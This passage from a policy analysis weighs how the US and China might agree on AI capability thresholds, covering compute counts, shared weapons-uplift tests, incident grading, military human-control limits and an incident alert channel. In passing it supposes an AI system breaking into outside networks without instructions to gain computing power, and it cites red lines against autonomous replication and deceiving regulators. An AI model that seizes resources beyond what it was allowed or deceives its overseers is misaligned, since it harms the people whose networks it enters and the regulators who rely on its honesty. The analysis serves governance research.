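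The Framework's scope includes models kept in the laboratory, because version 2.0 has technical recommendations for each stage of the life cycle, according to SESEC. But the Framework is voluntary. China's binding registration rule applies only to services with the potential to influence or mobilise the public, so it wouldn't cover an internal research tool.

The registration threshold in version 1.0, based on "computing and reasoning capacities", fits this case better than any of these rules because it would cover a system that wasn't on the market or in a sensitive industry. Reasoning capacity is also close to what makes the research model unusual. But version 1.0 gives no number or test for the threshold, so the developer couldn't know whether it had to register.

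The incident channel probably wouldn't cover a model that automates AI research as long as the model followed instructions. The two governments haven't defined an incident, and even a control incident, as the US defines it, requires an AI agent to act without instructions. In NSPM-11, incident response means dealing with degraded performance, lost data or leaks, whereas this model would be working well. Either government could raise research automation in the dialogue, which covers AI's risks and benefits, but neither has promised to tell the other about such a model.

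Each rule could apply if the case changed slightly, but the trigger would be something other than the model's ability to do research.

| Change to the case | Rule that could then apply |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further, with another 6 × 10^25 operations | The 2023 compute threshold, if it were still in force, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26 |
| The developer decides to release the model, which is also very good at hacking | The 2026 cyber test, if the developer takes part |
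| A Chinese power company uses the model to run its grid | The Chinese grading scheme, probably at level 4 or 5 |
| The model breaks into outside computers, without instructions, to get more computing power | The incident channel, under most plausible definitions |

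## Which thresholds both governments could accept

No text that both governments have endorsed contains a complete capability threshold. The table compares the main texts on the four parts a threshold needs. A dash marks a missing part.

| Text | Measure | Line | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 (revoked) | Operations used in training | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | The developer counts, the Commerce Department can check | Mandatory report |
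| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Risk level | — | — | — |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 (both governments) | Capability relative to other models | Level of "today's most advanced models" | Each government | — |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 (US only) | Help with weapons, evasion of oversight | — | — | — |
| Lima statement, 2024 (both governments) | — | Human control over nuclear use (a role limit) | — | — |
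| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Cyber and weapons risks | — | CAISI tests, with no power to rule | — |
| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Risk | — | — | — |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Scenario, intelligence, scale of use | Five levels, no test scores | Each sector's regulators adapt the levels | Stricter safeguards, recommended only |
| US Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Cyber capabilities | Secret | NSA director | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |
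| Dialogue texts, September 2026 (both governments) | "Incidents", undefined | — | — | Contact through a channel |

Only the two American executive orders have an entry in every column that an official could apply. Trump revoked the first, and the threshold in the second is secret. None of the three texts that both governments endorsed assigns anyone to settle disputed cases.

A partial agreement could still be useful. For example, the two governments could use the same measure but each set its own threshold.

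### What comparisons of the two countries' documents found

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Sixteen came from companies and most of the rest from government bodies. The researchers read each document line by line in its original language and tagged 241 Chinese and 189 American passages by the risk or governance method each discussed, using categories adapted from the AGORA database.

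Two authors then graded the overlap on each subject independently and settled their differences by discussion. "Strong" meant that most of the material agreed, "moderate" that it partly agreed but had key differences, and "weak" that most of it showed different understandings or emphases. They didn't calculate how often their independent grades matched, so another team might grade some subjects differently.

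| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting stakeholders |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, lack of robustness, lack of interpretability | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, external audits, licensing and registration, watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on inputs such as computing power, liability, pilot schemes |

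The moderate overlaps are more useful here than the strong ones, which have little to do with thresholds, because a capability threshold needs both an agreed danger and a way to test for it. The weak overlap on risk assessments suggests that a common grading scale would be hard to agree on.

The findings are dated, partly because 161 of the 189 American passages came from executive-branch documents. Biden's order, a prominent source, has since been revoked. Chinese positions have changed too. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern about self-replication and evasion of human control in the Chinese documents, but far more in the American ones. Since then, TC260 and Xi have warned about loss of control, while the White House left it off the list of dangers in its 2025 plan. The overlap may be as large as before, with the two governments' roles partly reversed.

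An earlier study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), collected individual and joint statements about the gravest dangers of AI. Some of the strongest came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, unofficial meetings between scientists from China and other countries. In 2024 the participants warned that AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". At their Beijing meeting, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, they set red lines, including one against autonomous replication and one against deceiving regulators. These red lines are closer to capability thresholds than anything the two governments have signed, but the scientists spoke only for themselves.

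### A fixed compute number

A joint compute threshold has some support in China. TC260 once proposed registering systems above an unspecified level of "computing and reasoning capacities". Siddiqui and colleagues also found draft AI laws written by Chinese legal scholars and industry experts that would base registration or licensing on a model's capability or training compute. In the United States, support now comes from California and New York rather than the federal government.

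The most obvious obstacle is Trump's opposition to global regulation that could control or stifle AI, which he stated at the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A fixed numerical threshold would also affect mainly American companies. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about five times as much of the leading AI supercomputers' capacity as China. If large training runs followed the same ratio, American developers would report five for every Chinese one.

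China would worry more about later uses of the number. In less than 15 months, the Commerce Department turned 10^26 from a reporting threshold into an export control, the kind of barrier China opposed in its 2023 Initiative.

The smallest change that could meet both objections is for each government to tell the other every year how many models its companies had trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would not name the models or place any duty on the companies, and both would promise not to use the number in export rules. Washington could get a rough count from the reports that California already requires, while Beijing would have to ask its developers.

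The promise about exports would be the hardest to obtain. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Neither government could tell from the count what the models could do, either. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest discussing compute thresholds in unofficial dialogues, which is probably the right place for them at present.

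### A shared capability test

Both governments have said they want to work with others on testing. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating models before release, and China's 2025 Action Plan proposed a testing system and platforms for recognising safety assessments. The two governments would find it difficult to agree on who controls the tests.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke in May of building American practices and values into AI models and then spreading them worldwide. The article also discusses American rules of January 2026 that require certain AI chips to pass through the United States for testing before they reach Chinese buyers. The rules raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and the researchers argue that, to Beijing, accepting them could amount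 to recognising Washington's authority over supply chains. Chinese officials would object to sending Chinese models to an American laboratory for much the same reasons.

The objection would be much weaker if each government tested only its own companies' models, using a method the two wrote together. The NSA could keep its classified cyber test. The joint method could start by testing whether models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which Asia Society considers perhaps the most tractable subject for early technical exchange. Neither government wants third parties to learn how to make these weapons, whereas Chinese hacking of American infrastructure makes cyber capabilities awkward to discuss.

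Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting. According to Asia Society, China's testing institutes don't appear to have comparable links to security agencies for classified work. The two governments might therefore find it easier to start with biology or chemistry than with nuclear weapons.

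The two sides would also have to agree on what a weapons test measures. Siddiqui and colleagues found that CAICT, a Chinese government research academy, classed its tests of models on hazardous chemicals as "content security", the same category as gambling and pornography. In his order, Biden asked how much AI added to what a person could already do with the internet.

Content tests and uplift tests can give opposite results. Suppose model A refuses 99% of questions about nerve agents but gives expert help to anyone who gets past the refusals, while model B answers every question but only repeats what is in school textbooks. A content test would pass A and fail B. An uplift test run with the models' safeguards removed would do the reverse. The uplift test is the better basis for a capability threshold, especially for open-weight models.

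The two governments would find it harder to agree on what should happen after a bad test result. Bessent said in May that he wanted to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", but when a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them. China's leading companies mostly release their models this way, and the Trump administration encourages American companies to do the same. A joint duty to withhold dangerous weights would therefore conflict with both governments' policies. A joint commitment to test models before publishing their weights would be compatible with those policies, although Washington would probably insist on keeping it voluntary.

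### A common risk-grading scale

China has asked for tiered management of AI since 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, both governments accepted the idea of classifying risks, but the same passage lets each country do so according to its "national circumstances". China has continued to insist on that freedom, and the United States has no national scale to align with a Chinese one. The Trump administration would probably see a shared scale for AI products as the sort of burdensome foreign rule that CAISI is instructed to resist.

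Grading incidents instead of systems would avoid most of this disagreement. American officials would not have to grade any company's product, and China would not have to change its five levels. Officials could also judge an incident by the harm it caused, as Chinese officials do under the country's workplace accident rules.

A simple scale could have three steps. At the first, an AI system enters an outside network but interrupts nothing. At the second, an essential service stops. At the third, people are seriously hurt or die. The Australian portal case would be at the first step, while a blackout caused by an AI agent would be at the second or third. The governments could allow a day for an alert at the first step and an hour for the others. Officials could use the scale to judge how urgent a message is, but it would not warn them about a dangerous model that had not yet caused harm.

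### A further role limit

Bessent's broadest description of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the same interview, according to AsiaOne, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The narrower version would be much easier for the Pentagon to accept. A ship's defence system that automatically shoots down an incoming missile is not launching a major operation, and if an officer sends out drones that choose their own targets, a human has launched the operation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons can permit both, so Washington could adopt this sentence without changing its rules.

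China has not publicly confirmed either version. In Xinhua's Chinese-language readout of the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout does not include a military limit. Bessent's narrower sentence is compatible with Xi's general principle, and the omission is not a refusal. The smallest step would be for China to publish the same sentence, as it did after Lima. The next obvious opportunity is Trump and Xi's expected meeting in Miami in mid-December.

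The two governments could also extend the Lima statement, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, to the warnings and recommendations that precede that decision. Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). That dialogue may be a venue for the extension, though the declaration doesn't mention AI. Including Russia would bring in a country with one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, but a third government would then have to agree to the wording.

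Of the five candidates, a role limit probably has the best chance of early agreement. It also does the least to identify dangerous models.

### An incident criterion

The two governments have already accepted a channel for AI incidents and now need to define which incidents it covers. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described the original proposal as covering incidents that threaten national security. Under that wording, each government would judge which incidents were serious enough, and China reportedly doesn't want the United States to control the definition.

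Both governments have at least endorsed reciprocity as a principle for resolving this. ChinaTechNews quotes Bessent as wanting a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", and China's readout from Shenzhen lists reciprocity (对等) alongside respect and fairness. A definition that placed identical duties on both governments would satisfy that principle. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails is a separate obstacle. A short definition that placed no new duty on companies could avoid it, but the US government would then depend on companies to report incidents voluntarily or under state law.

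The smallest workable criterion might cover only cases where an AI system run from one country enters a government or essential-service network in the other without permission. Officials would not need to decide whether the entry threatened national security. Each government would have a clear interest in being alerted, because the affected network would be its own. This criterion would miss both the Australian portal case and the false report about the Chinese cargo ship, but the governments could add other events later.

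Espionage complicates even this criterion. Intelligence agencies can use AI agents to enter foreign networks, and neither government will report its own operations. If the United States reliably reported accidents, China could infer that an American intrusion without an alert was deliberate. American officials might then be tempted to send false alerts to disguise spying, which would make real alerts less credible. The governments could reduce this temptation by requiring evidence with each alert, such as the name of the company and the time its agent stopped.

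According to the Chinese readout, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". That plan could include a threshold definition. The readout doesn't specify whether the plan will cover AI, but it does list super intelligence, agriculture and energy as areas Trump named for closer cooperation.

### How much the dialogue should attempt

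MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts, without the two governments trading concessions. They propose a short list of risks to discuss: cyberattacks, help with weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Red lines and limits on releases might come later, once the two sides trust each other more. The dialogue would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop releasing open models.

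Two other proposals are more ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggested a crisis mechanism in which the governments would define red lines for dangers such as AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and military escalation.

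The September agreement was closer to the modest proposal. The governments created a channel without defining red lines for it, much like the commitment MacCarthy and Schonander had suggested to get in touch about urgent developments. The Lima statement also fits their model. But an exchange meant only to share information could continue for years without producing a threshold. Officials will have to do some bargaining anyway, because the incident channel already needs a negotiated definition.

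Asia Society argues that even a political agreement might produce no results, because technical skill and political authority sit in different agencies in both countries. It expects the process to take at least one to two years. CAISI's apparent Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that doesn't itself test models. Asia Society also says that American officials, including those at CAISI, have not seriously engaged with China's AI safety researchers.

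This argument is strongest for a shared capability test, which would need skilled testers on both sides and someone with authority to act on their results. It matters much less for a role limit, as the Lima statement shows. In the United States, the NSA director can now set a threshold, but Beijing would hardly accept the director as a neutral tester.

The Fudan researchers' proposals are closer to the modest approach than to arms control. The researchers want the two countries to strengthen "safety baselines" and expand their list of common understandings, but they don't name a capability or a level. They see a shared interest in keeping terrorists and criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also say the chip issue is the test of both sides' sincerity that is easiest to verify. If Chinese officials agree, keeping export controls off the agenda won't stop them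 from judging American safety proposals by American chip policy.

China also has its own reason to cooperate on cyber risks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Beijing first suspected Anthropic's Mythos was hype or a pretext for denying China access. It then began to worry that American companies could build powerful cyber tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese telecommunications and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing an incentive to support a protocol on misuse, escalation and crisis communication. But China sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it may support alerts about agents more readily than limits on their capabilities.

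Sceptics expect each government to use thresholds to hold the other back, and there is evidence for this. McGuire wants limits on Chinese AI alongside tighter export controls that would preserve the largest possible American lead. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. China objects in detail to American restrictions but becomes vague when a precise rule would restrict its own developers.

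The sceptics' case is strongest against thresholds that would affect one country's companies more than the other's, as a compute threshold or a capability limit probably would. It is weaker against a role limit or a single reportable event, because both governments would take on the same duty at the same time. A government that wanted to show good faith could propose a threshold that its own companies would reach first. The United States could propose a limit on cyber capabilities, where CAISI has found American models well ahead. China could offer mandatory tests before its companies release open weights.
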